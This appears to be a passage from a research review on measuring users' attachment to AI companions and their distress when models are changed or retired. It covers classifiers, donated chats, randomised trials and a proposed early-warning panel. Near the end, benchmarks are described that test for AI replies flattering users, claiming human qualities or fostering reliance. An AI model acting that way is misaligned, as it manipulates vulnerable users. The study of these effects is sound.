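Not all of them were attached to the model. OpenAI says the subscribers who asked it in August to bring back GPT-4o mentioned creative work as well as the model's warmth. Some attached users may also have stopped using GPT-4o before January, because OpenAI had been moving sensitive conversations to other models for months.

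OpenAI could narrow this down with records it already has. It could count how many people had picked GPT-4o every day since August, how many of them exported their chats in the last two weeks, and how many cancelled after 13 February. It doesn't appear to have published any of these numbers.

### Moves between apps after the Chinese removals

A company can normally see that a user has left, but not where they went. ByteDance is an exception because it sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, another of its apps. It could count how many arrived, how many rebuilt an old character, and how many were still talking to that character a month later. Rebuilding the same character would be better evidence of attachment than trying a new one. One user, Tang, gave up on Maoxiang, but individual stories can't show how common any of these responses was.

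Even with a count of arrivals, outsiders couldn't calculate a rate, because the number of people who had a companion to lose is still unknown.

### How software classifies conversations

Timestamps show when someone used an AI, and classifiers can add some information about why. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers that OpenAI built for a joint project with the MIT Media Lab. For each classifier, a language model answers a question about a conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

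The program first applies five broad yes-or-no questions to the whole conversation, on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If an answer is yes, it applies the related questions from a list of 20 narrower ones, such as whether the user expresses affection or whether ChatGPT uses a pet name. This saves a lot of computing, since most chats contain little emotion. A user's score on each question is the share of their conversations where the answer is yes.

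A single message can flag a whole conversation, so longer conversations are more likely to produce false alarms. The team checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples, and it treats the results as descriptions of general patterns, not precise readings of individual conversations.

Several of the questions are about ChatGPT's replies. If a new model stops using pet names, the score for pet names drops on the day of the change, even if users feel the same as before. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use only the questions about users' messages. Even those could mislead, because people may express less affection to a model that deflects it.

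### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT's logs

Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They concentrated on people who were among ChatGPT's 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. About 6,000 of these people held most of their conversations in English.

Even in this group of heavy users, most people triggered most of the classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Emotional language was concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. This is further evidence that heavy use alone is a poor sign of attachment.

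The researchers also compared the logs of about 400 users with their survey answers. People who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in more of their conversations. People whose conversations contained more emotional language also reported more distress when the model changed. This is the study's most direct evidence on disruptions, but it relies on self-reported distress rather than what people did after a particular change.

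The team fitted a trend line to the scores of each user with at least 14 days of activity. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. The logs couldn't show whether the model or something else in those users' lives had caused the increases, which is one reason the project also included a randomised trial.

The data are from late 2024 and cover only English voice conversations. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 chats, most classifiers flagged voice conversations at 3 to 10 times the rate of text conversations. The proportions therefore can't be applied to people who type to their companions, or to today's models.

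### OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance

OpenAI later estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of all ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03% of all messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

The company looked for signs such as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", wellbeing or obligations. That definition combines attachment with dependence. It would probably leave out someone who loves an AI companion and still sees her friends, though she might grieve badly if the model disappeared.

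The two percentages suggest that the estimate relies on little text. If they cover the same week, each flagged user sent, on average, a fifth as many flagged messages as a typical user sends in total. If a typical user sends 25 messages a week, that would be five flagged messages.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and that small changes in method can alter the figures considerably. It accepted some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but did not publish its measure's precision or recall. The true figure could be well below 0.15%, or above it if many attached users never write anything the system detects.

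Two other numbers in the announcement describe the model's replies, though they are easy to misread as measures of users' attachment or reliance. Clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether replies were desirable. OpenAI also reported an 80% fall in replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate in 2026. It has since worked on recognising risks that emerge only over many messages, but it says this work focuses on self-harm and harm to others. It also said in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones, so a rise or fall in any new percentage could be due to a change in method rather than a change in users.

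### Chats that users donate

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to donate their chat histories, then compare those histories with what the users say about their use. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, 237 people donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% of survey respondents named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship, and 92.9% of those who donated their chats had at least one that a language model classified as companionship. A survey that asked only for the main reason would therefore miss many people who use the app as a companion at least sometimes.

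The 92.9% is probably too high as a measure of companionship, because it can include romantic role play by people mainly writing a story. It also conflicts with the paper's report that only 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had such a chat. Both figures could be true only if most donors had named companionship, which is unlikely given the 11.8%.

Replika and Character.AI users donated 155 chat histories to Nguyen and colleagues, who dealt with role play by excluding the 41 that consisted only of storytelling. The remaining 114 came from 110 adults. The researchers listed 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 harms. Three to five people coded each chat, and a label counted only if most of them agreed.

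At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chats, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five chats contained 61% of those messages. The 63.2% is also less alarming than it sounds, because many contented users both tell the AI about their private lives and treat it as a genuine companion, which were the two most common behaviours. In 16 chats (14%), users sought comfort from the AI in a way that the coders considered emotional dependence.

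The coders found harm connected with the AI in 12 chats (10.5%). Some of it came from poor replies, as when a man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him and it asked for his name. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so part of the overlap between overreliance and harm follows from the definitions.

Donated chats can also show how a user reacts when a companion seems to have changed. One woman complained to hers that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. A company could look for complaints like this after an update. They would be more direct evidence of identity discontinuity than a drop in hours of use.

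### How well the detector works

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open-weight language models could find the same behaviours. For each message, a model also saw up to five messages before it and five after. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are. They considered a detector satisfactory if it reached at least 0.70 for the behaviour itself and 0.80 when averaged with its score for messages without the behaviour. Twelve of the 14 behaviours met this standard. These are nine of the 14:

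| Behaviour | Times found | Chats | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Emotional dependence | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge emotional questions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Distress about the bond | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Saying that only the AI meets one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
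| Not needing to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Compulsive return | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These scores are optimistic because, for each behaviour, the researchers tried many combinations of model and prompt and reported the best one without testing it on new chats. Some of the highest scores also come from very few people. All 27 examples of distress about the bond were in two chats, so the detector may have recognised how those two people write.

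The test also contained one real case for every four other messages, whereas real cases are much rarer in ordinary chats. Emotional dependence, for example, appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages. If the detector's precision and recall for emotional dependence were both 0.78 in the test, it would find 78 of 100 real cases and raise 22 false alarms among 400 other messages, a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. At the same rates, in 10,000 ordinary messages it would find about 109 of the 140 real cases but raise over 500 false alarms, so only about one in six flagged messages would be a real case.

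The real result might be better than that, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult and showed a different behaviour from the list. If those messages caused all the false alarms, just over half of the flags would be right. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure how precise the detectors would be in everyday use.

No detector found compulsive return, the behaviour that matters most for someone like Maya. The human coders had found only one example, and they agreed on this label less than on any other. People seldom tell a companion that they have tried and failed to leave it, and are more likely to write about it elsewhere. *Frictionless Love* (2026) uses a language model to look for signs of addiction in posts about AI companions. It includes relapse among the signs and gives the model an example of someone who keeps reinstalling the app.

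Timestamps would be a better way to find compulsive return, but only 63 people's donated histories included them, and half of those histories covered less than about three hours. A company has months of timestamps for the same accounts, so it could see who repeatedly deletes an app and reinstalls it a day later.

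## Experiments that change or withdraw an AI on purpose

Even a complete usage record can't show what a user would have done if the company hadn't changed the companion. Researchers can get closer to an answer by making the change themselves and randomly choosing which users get it.

### What random assignment settles

Because Replika's filters reached all its users, researchers could only compare forum posts from different times. An experiment instead randomly assigns each participant to a group whose companion changes or a group whose companion stays the same. Lonely people, people in love with their companion and people who have just lost a job are about equally likely to land in either group, and the news and the time of year affect both groups alike. If the people whose companion changed end up more upset, the change is the cause, apart from a chance difference whose likely size researchers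 can calculate.

An experiment can also separate things that happen together in real life. Replika users lost a feature, felt that their companion had turned cold, and could get the old version back seven weeks later. An experiment can make the companion colder for two groups and let only one of them restore the old version.

Researchers don't run the companion apps, and making someone's long-term companion act cold would inflict the harm they want to study. Instead, they have asked companion users to imagine a change, given people a new chatbot for a few weeks, or paid people who mostly use AI as a tool to stop using it. None of these experiments actually takes a companion away from someone attached to it.

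### A companion that turns cold

De Freitas and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two days beforehand, they had asked about the use of AI companions in a survey full of unrelated questions, so that people couldn't easily guess which answer would get them in. They still had to drop 179 of the 499 participants because they turned out not to use a companion app. Of the remaining 320, 55% saw their companion as a friend and 77% had no subscription, so they were probably less devoted than people on the Replika forums.

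Participants imagined that the company had updated their app that day. Half read that their companion thought and acted as before. The other half read that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold towards them. Half of each group also read that users could return to the original companion. Everyone then rated two statements about mourning. These are the average scores out of 100:

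| | No way back | Old version available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 | −11.6 |
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 | +7.7 |
| Effect of coldness | 42.1 | 22.8 | −19.3 |

Coldness greatly increased mourning in both columns. The effect of offering restoration depended on whether the companion had turned cold, which statisticians call an interaction. The offer lowered mourning among people whose companion had turned cold and raised it among people whose companion had not changed, so it had no significant effect on average.

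The rise from 8 to 16 looks odd, since nobody in that row had lost anything. De Freitas and colleagues suggest the offer made people wonder whether the update had changed something they couldn't see. That seems reasonable, because a company that offers to bring back "the original" implies that the current version is different. The result may also depend on the wording, since two statements on the same page didn't fit together well. Telling people that the option had always been there would probably remove the suspicion, and a further experiment could test this.

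The interaction also overstates how much restoration helps. The effect of coldness on mourning was 19 points smaller when users could go back, but nearly 8 of those points come from higher scores among people whose companion had not changed. For a company that has made its companions colder, the relevant figure is the 12-point fall among people whose companion did change. Even when they could restore the old version, these people mourned more than twice as much as people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed (39 against 16). They also rated the break in the companion's identity much higher, at 70 out of 100 compared with 23.

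Restoration was also immediate in the scenario, so this experiment can't show how much of the benefit would remain if users had to wait as long as Replika users did.

### What imagination leaves out

People may misjudge how a loss would feel. The scenario also describes the change in two sentences, whereas a real user would find out over several evenings, try different prompts, argue with the companion and perhaps read a forum. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may have drawn attention to changes people would not otherwise have noticed.

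Participants may also have given the answers they thought were expected. Someone who reads that her companion now rejects her, and is then asked about mourning, can guess that she is supposed to report grief. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because only one group reads the sad story. The finding that coldness is much worse than no change probably still holds, but the score of 51 isn't a reliable estimate of how much grief a real update would cause.

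### Improvements that people mourn

A second experiment, with 302 companion users, tested whether an update could hurt people while making the product better. One group imagined no change. Another imagined that the companion had become much better at language, could easily understand the context of their feelings and stayed on topic. A third imagined that it could now talk to thousands more people at once, and that while talking to them it was also talking to over 8,000 other users and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. De Freitas and colleagues took the third scenario from the film *Her*, in which a man discovers this about his AI girlfriend.

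| Imagined update | Mourning | Identity discontinuity | "More capable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 | 18 | – |
| Better language | 21 | 46 | 83 |
| In love with many others | 40 | 57 | 77 |

People saw both updated versions as technically more capable, and they mourned the old companion more in both cases. But the score of 40 is weak evidence that technical improvements cause grief, because the participants had just learned that their companion loved 600 other people. Most would presumably call that infidelity, regardless of whether the software had improved.

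The language update is the better test, and its effect was small. It raised mourning by 7.5 points, about as much as merely offering restoration did in the other experiment when nothing had changed. Perhaps any hint that the companion has changed raises mourning by a few points. Most people in this group hardly mourned, so the result doesn't suggest that companies should stop improving their models.

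### Identity discontinuity as the link

De Freitas and colleagues argue that these updates cause mourning because users feel they have lost the original companion. They tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here identity discontinuity. They multiplied how much the update raised identity discontinuity by how much higher mourning was for each extra point of identity discontinuity among people who had read about the same update.

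In the second experiment, the published figures imply that each extra point of identity discontinuity went with about 0.54 points of mourning:

| Update | Rise in discontinuity | Mourning through the link | Total rise in mourning | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better language | 27.3 | 14.9 | 7.5 | −7.3 |
| In love with many others | 38.8 | 21.1 | 26.1 | +5.0 |

For the language update, the link accounts for twice as much mourning as there was. The model fits only if better language would have reduced mourning by 7 points had the companion still felt like the same one. That may be true, since people like being understood. But the result could also mean that people can notice a change in someone without feeling they have lost them, as a woman might when her husband comes back from a course speaking fluent Italian.

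In the coldness experiment, coldness raised mourning by about 32 points on average, and the link accounts for about 31 of them. A result this close to perfect is a little suspicious, because the questions about mourning and identity were on the same page and someone who hated the update could have agreed strongly with all of them.

The weakness is in the second number. The experiment randomly assigned which update people read about, so the update did cause the rise in identity discontinuity, but it did not randomise how much discontinuity each person felt. People who are very attached may feel both more discontinuity and more grief, or people may feel grief first and then decide that the companion has become someone else. The analysis would give much the same result in either case as it would if discontinuity caused the grief.

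De Freitas and colleagues also changed their plan after seeing the data. They had preregistered a model in which restoration softened the grief that follows a perceived loss of identity, but they reported one in which restoration reduced the perception itself, because that model fit the data better. They disclose this change, but a model chosen for its fit needs a new sample to confirm it.

Randomising what participants believe would be more convincing. Researchers could show everyone the same cold replies, but tell half that a filter was blocking their old companion and the other half that a new model had replaced it. If the second group mourned more, the difference would have to come from what they believed about the companion's identity. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that forum users already divide between roughly these two explanations, so both would be believable.

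### A warning before the end

The experiments described so far involve only imagined losses. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ended a real interaction, though apparently with an AI that participants had met in the study. The 26 participants talked to an immersive AI companion that then either stopped without warning or ended the interaction after advance notice. People who had notice felt less loss, and the difference was greatest for sadness. Advance notice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss scores that remained after statistical adjustment, a large effect (p = 0.011).

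The estimate is also very uncertain because the study had only 26 participants. In a study this small, only a large difference can reach statistical significance, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect. The study also reports that a warning helped most among people who related to the AI as they would to a person (an effect of 1.55 standard deviations, against 0.81 for the others). If the groups were of equal size, each figure compares six or seven people with six or seven others, which is far too few to tell whether the two effects differ. The small sample also makes the finding that the warning did no commercial harm weak evidence.

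In their study of real disruptions, Do and colleagues found no reliable difference in the immediate rise in distress between changes that companies communicated well and those they communicated badly. This result and Kim and colleagues' can both be right, because Kim and colleagues tested the end of an acquaintance, where a warning mostly prevents a shock. Warning users that a companion they have had for two years will shut down can also prevent a shock, but it doesn't reduce the loss itself.

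### Weeks with an assigned chatbot

Other trials instead give people a chatbot and see whether they become attached to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known, a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Phang and colleagues add that the team registered its questions in advance and paid participants $100.

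The first version of the results, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. But the assignment affected time spent. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people assigned text. Comparing people who spent the same time might therefore mean comparing an unusually keen text user with an average voice user, so the groups are no longer comparable in the way random assignment made them. A revised summary of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* on the Media Lab's site reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

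People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but usage time wasn't randomly assigned, so lonelier people may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month was better or worse than not using it.

The null result doesn't rule out dependence in ordinary life either. Participants were paid to use the AI and averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, so few were likely to become dependent on it. Most (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

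One later result from the same trial did differ by condition. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report that after a month of personal conversations, the preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and the preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Neither preference changed much among people who discussed impersonal subjects. The result needs replicating because it is a stated preference from a survey and wasn't among the four main outcomes. Preferring an AI is also milder than depending on it. Someone who got decent advice from ChatGPT about her sister may say she would ask it again, even if she doesn't need it.

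### An AI that seeks a relationship

The trial by Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute changed the AI's personality with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more willing to claim feelings and more interested in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers chose this method over written instructions partly because users can override those instructions through conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered models hardly changed.

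They then assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, from coldest to warmest, for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional subjects and half politics. Half had an AI that remembered earlier conversations. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

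Sadness was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the distant ones. This is the most direct randomised evidence that an AI's behaviour affects distress at separation. The weekly rise in sadness across all versions is harder to interpret, because everyone was also approaching the end of a paid study. The loss of payment doesn't explain the 6-point gap, because people with relationship-seeking and distant versions were paid the same.

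Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, not the warmest. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. That fits the idea that personality matters more than stored facts, but nobody in the trial had more than a month of shared history to lose.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation. Although it would take extra time for no extra pay, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 among those who left at once. In a parallel study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

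After a month, the AI's warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, with differences close to zero for both. People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but the difference (0.06 standard deviations) is too small for most of them to notice.

Kirk and colleagues also report a pattern they call dependency, in which a person's sadness at endings grows while their enjoyment falls. It appeared in 23% of participants. Relationship-seeking AI produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when combined with emotional conversations. The label is too strong for the evidence, because the classification uses only the direction of each person's two trends and doesn't require any harm to daily life. Even a tiny rise in sadness and a tiny fall in enjoyment are enough to qualify.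 Long-term couples might well show the same pattern.

Shorter trials show why a comparison group matters. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study by De Freitas and others, people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week among people who had no chatbot. The researchers thought the daily check-ins might have felt caring to participants. At the University of British Columbia, researchers assigned new students to chat with "Sam", a bot designed as an ideal supportive friend, to text another student, or to write one sentence a day in a journal. The trial lasted two weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only texting a student reduced loneliness over time.

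### People paid to go without

At least one trial has had people give up AI for a randomly assigned period. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned them to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages from any device. These measures could have missed someone who used a different assistant on a phone.

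Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw more people in person and felt more supported. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours didn't differ significantly. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but how many hours a day they used it made no difference. In written answers, some described asking relatives or colleagues about things they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

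The effect on loneliness is small and fairly fragile. The researchers planned the sample to detect an effect three times as large, and the main result (p = 0.028) is not corrected for testing several outcomes. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the one-day group earned $5.71 for complying and the two-week group earned $80.

This only appears to conflict with the evidence that losing a companion causes distress. 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The break was voluntary, and participants knew when it would end. The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would exclude almost anyone who thought of ChatGPT as a partner.

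A smaller study shows the same kind of selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten Korean students and professionals to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers deliberately excluded emotional reliance. Participants were frustrated, postponed tasks and felt awkward about asking people for help, so even practical users can find a few days without AI unpleasant.

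### A withdrawal trial with companion users

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to go without an AI companion they were attached to. Ethics boards usually approve a trial only when there is real uncertainty about which group will do better. There is some uncertainty here, because the Replika studies suggest that a loss would hurt, while Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a break might bring some people closer to others. Companies already impose such losses on users without asking them or checking on them afterwards. This makes it more valuable to know the effects, but it doesn't entitle researchers to treat people the same way.

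A cautious trial could divide adult volunteers into three groups for one week. The first would keep their AI companion, the second would lose access to it but could use any other chatbot, and the third would use no AI at all. If the second group was more distressed than the first, the cause would be the loss of one particular AI, as attachment predicts. Any further distress in the third group would come from having no AI at all, and so from habit, dependence or practical reliance. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups would take about 175 people in each, or roughly 660 in total if a fifth dropped out. A one-day pause with a few dozen people would be a sensible first step.

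**Consent.** Volunteers would need to know that they might miss the companion badly, that they could have it back at any time, and that they would be paid in full if they stopped early. Zhao and colleagues tied most of the payment to compliance, which is reasonable for people giving up a writing aid. In this trial, it could pressure someone to endure real distress for money. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe how people get stuck when they can't tell whether a companion is gone, so participants should also have a fixed return date and a guarantee that they will get the same version back. Only the company could guarantee that, so the trial would need its cooperation. Knowing that the companion will return would make the trial easier on participants but less like a real shutdown.

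The trial should exclude minors, people with recent suicidal thoughts or self-harm, people who rely on the companion in a crisis and people with nobody else to talk to. The University of Calgary study *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* excludes anyone with a severe, unmanaged mental health condition that could make taking part risky. These exclusions would remove many of the people for whom losing the companion is most dangerous, so the trial would probably underestimate the harm to them.

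**Stopping rule.** Participants would answer a short questionnaire every day. If a participant mentioned suicidal thoughts, or scored above a preset distress limit two days in a row, the trial team would restore the companion at once and a clinician would call. An independent board would review the results after the first 60 people, and would halt the whole trial after any serious harm linked to the pause. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for ending a conversation and reporting harm, and a similar button could restore access in this trial.

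The main outcome could be longing for the companion on the third day. Secondary outcomes could be sleep, missed work, loneliness, time with other people and attempts to open the app. Researchers should analyze all participants in the groups they were assigned to, including those who dropped out. Asking for the companion back would also count as an outcome, because if the most distressed people left and the analysis ignored them, the remaining participants would look calm. Surveys two and four weeks later would show whether any distress had passed and whether people had returned to using the companion as much as before.

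## Building an early warning and testing a planned change

Companies will retire more models before anyone runs such a trial. A company planning a retirement needs to know which users the change might seriously hurt, and early enough to revise the plan. Nobody has shown that an existing measure can identify these users in time. Researchers have the components of such a measure, and a scheduled retirement would be a good chance to test them.

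### What a warning has to do

An early warning has to come before users hear about the change, so a company would have to collect scores routinely, perhaps every three months, even when no change is planned.

The score also has to rise as a person's attachment or dependence grows. A personality questionnaire might identify people who bond easily, but their scores would be much the same after two years with a companion as on the first day. Hours of use do change, but often for unrelated reasons such as a new job.

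The hardest requirement is predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts a later outcome, such as distress after a loss. None of the scales for attachment to an AI has met this requirement. The company should also decide in advance what it will do about a high score, because collecting intimate information serves no purpose if the company has nothing to offer the people it flags.

### A panel of four signals

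A company could combine four signals. The choice of signals is a proposal, and the table's last column shows how much of it is guesswork.

| Signal | What to record | What supports it | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scale | Closeness, expected mourning compared with a favourite app, and days when the AI cost the user sleep, work or company | People who call an AI a friend or partner score higher on attachment scales | That people who expect to mourn are the ones who do |
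| Behaviour | Repeated attempts to connect during outages, then use at hours when the person is normally offline | Posts about anxiety and poor sleep during Character.AI outages | That a reaction to a few hours' outage predicts the reaction to a permanent loss |
| Conversation | Signs of overreliance that recur over several weeks | ChatGPT users with more emotional conversations reported more distress when the model changed | That software can find the few people at serious risk in ordinary chats |
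| Offline support | How many people the user could turn to tonight | Users with fewer people around them relied more on chatbots for companionship | That having people to turn to softens the loss of an AI |

The evidence on offline support, which Do and colleagues take from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't show whether the small social circle or the reliance on a chatbot came first. But knowing whether a user has offline support may change what a company offers more than any other signal, because someone without friends can't follow advice to call one.

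The conversation signal could easily flag too many people. In the donated chats Nguyen and colleagues studied, a rule that reacted to any single sign of overreliance would flag about six times as many conversations as contained visible harm. The researchers recommend responding to patterns that recur and build on one another, and matching the response to the pattern. A woman who once tells her AI companion that it listens better than her sister does needs no intervention. If she says so every week, lets the companion decide whether she should visit her sister, and then stops visiting, the company has better reason to check on her.

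Reading chats is also the most intrusive part of the panel, so it would make sense to start with the other three signals and add this one only if it clearly improves the predictions.

The company shouldn't add the four signals together, because attachment and dependence call for different help. An attached user may want a chance to say goodbye, while a dependent user may need help coping at night.

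### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users, and losing the companion would put 0.5% of them (the base rate) at serious risk. Suppose also that the panel catches 80% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented.

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
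| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 400 of the 5,375 flagged people, or about 7%, are at serious risk. False alarms outnumber real cases because the 5% false alarm rate applies to the people not at serious risk, a group 199 times as large as the group at risk. OpenAI makes the same point about detecting rare conversations, which it compares to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

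The panel would still be informative, since a flagged person is about 15 times as likely to be at risk as the average user. But it couldn't justify a drastic response. Half-hour calls from a clinician to every flagged person would take about 2,700 hours, nearly 2,500 of them with people who weren't at serious risk. Some of those people would also learn that the company regards their relationship as a symptom. An invitation to export chats or talk to a support worker costs little and does little harm if the flag is wrong. The company could offer the export to all 100,000 users, which would also reach the 100 at-risk people the panel missed.

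A second check would help. Suppose everyone flagged answers further questions that again catch 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. That leaves 320 real cases and about 249 false alarms, so 56% of the remaining flags are right, although the company now misses 180 of the 500 people at risk. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably flag contented, devoted users. If the second check repeated 30% of the first check's false alarms, only 18% of the remaining flags would be right.

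Focusing on the people a change will affect may help more. Suppose 2,000 users still choose the model the company plans to retire, and 5% of them are at serious risk. The original panel would correctly flag 80 of those 100 people and wrongly flag 95 others, so nearly half of the people flagged would be at serious risk.

Each flag is also a record that someone may be emotionally fragile, and in the first example 93% of those records would be wrong. Such records can also change owners. If the court approves the sale of Character.AI, adult users' chat histories will pass to the company that won the bankruptcy auction. A company could also exploit the scores commercially, because the people who would suffer most from losing a companion are probably the ones who would pay most to keep it. A company that runs such a panel should ask users to opt in, keep the scores away from its pricing and marketing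 staff, and delete them when the follow-up ends. Asking for consent could bias the sample, since the people who decline may differ from those who agree.

### Testing the panel on a real change

A scheduled retirement lets researchers test directly whether early-warning scores predict distress. They would score users before the announcement, fix the formula and publish their predictions, then measure distress with a separate survey. If that survey repeated the panel's questions, people who tend to give high answers would do so both times, creating a correlation even if the scores didn't predict distress.

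The test also needs users who haven't lost the model yet. The company can provide them by retiring the model in stages and choosing at random who goes first. Here are invented distress scores out of 100, two weeks after the first stage:

| | Still have the model | Have lost it | Effect of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High panel score | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Low panel score | 21 | 25 | 4 |

Among people who have lost the model, high scorers are 35 points more distressed than low scorers, but among people who still have it the gap is already 21 points. Losing the model adds 18 points of distress for high scorers and 4 for low scorers, and the panel has predicted the effect of the loss only to the extent of that 14-point difference. Without the figures for people who still have the model, a panel that only detected unhappy people would look like a good early warning.

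The panel should also predict distress better than simpler measures do. If agreement with the single statement "I would mourn the loss of (name)" predicts distress as well as all four signals together, the company has no reason to analyse users' chats.

Serious outcomes are difficult to predict because they are rare. Statisticians often recommend at least 100 cases for checking a prediction, and at a rate of 0.5% that means following 20,000 users. Most retirements would affect too few users. A first study could predict something more common, such as missing several days of work or sleep, and researchers could later pool serious cases from several companies. They would also need to test any successful formula on a different product, because one that works for ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o may fail for Replika users who face a new filter.

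Helping flagged users complicates the test, because if they recover with the company's support, the panel's predictions will look wrong. The company could address this by giving everyone basic support and offering something extra, such as a check-in call, to a random half of the people with middling scores. Everyone with the highest scores should get the call.

### Testing the model before release

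Developers can also test the replacement model for replies that might encourage reliance. The benchmark *INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. Reinforcing replies include, for instance, those that flatter the user, claim human qualities or present the chatbot as better than human company. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests models interactively in Chinese and English and is meant to distinguish warmth from substance, because a fluent, sympathetic reply can still flatter a user who needed to be challenged.

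OpenAI made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing in October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies, as graded by language models, rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. The starting score was low partly because OpenAI had built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, which is a clear improvement but a smaller one than the automated scores suggest.

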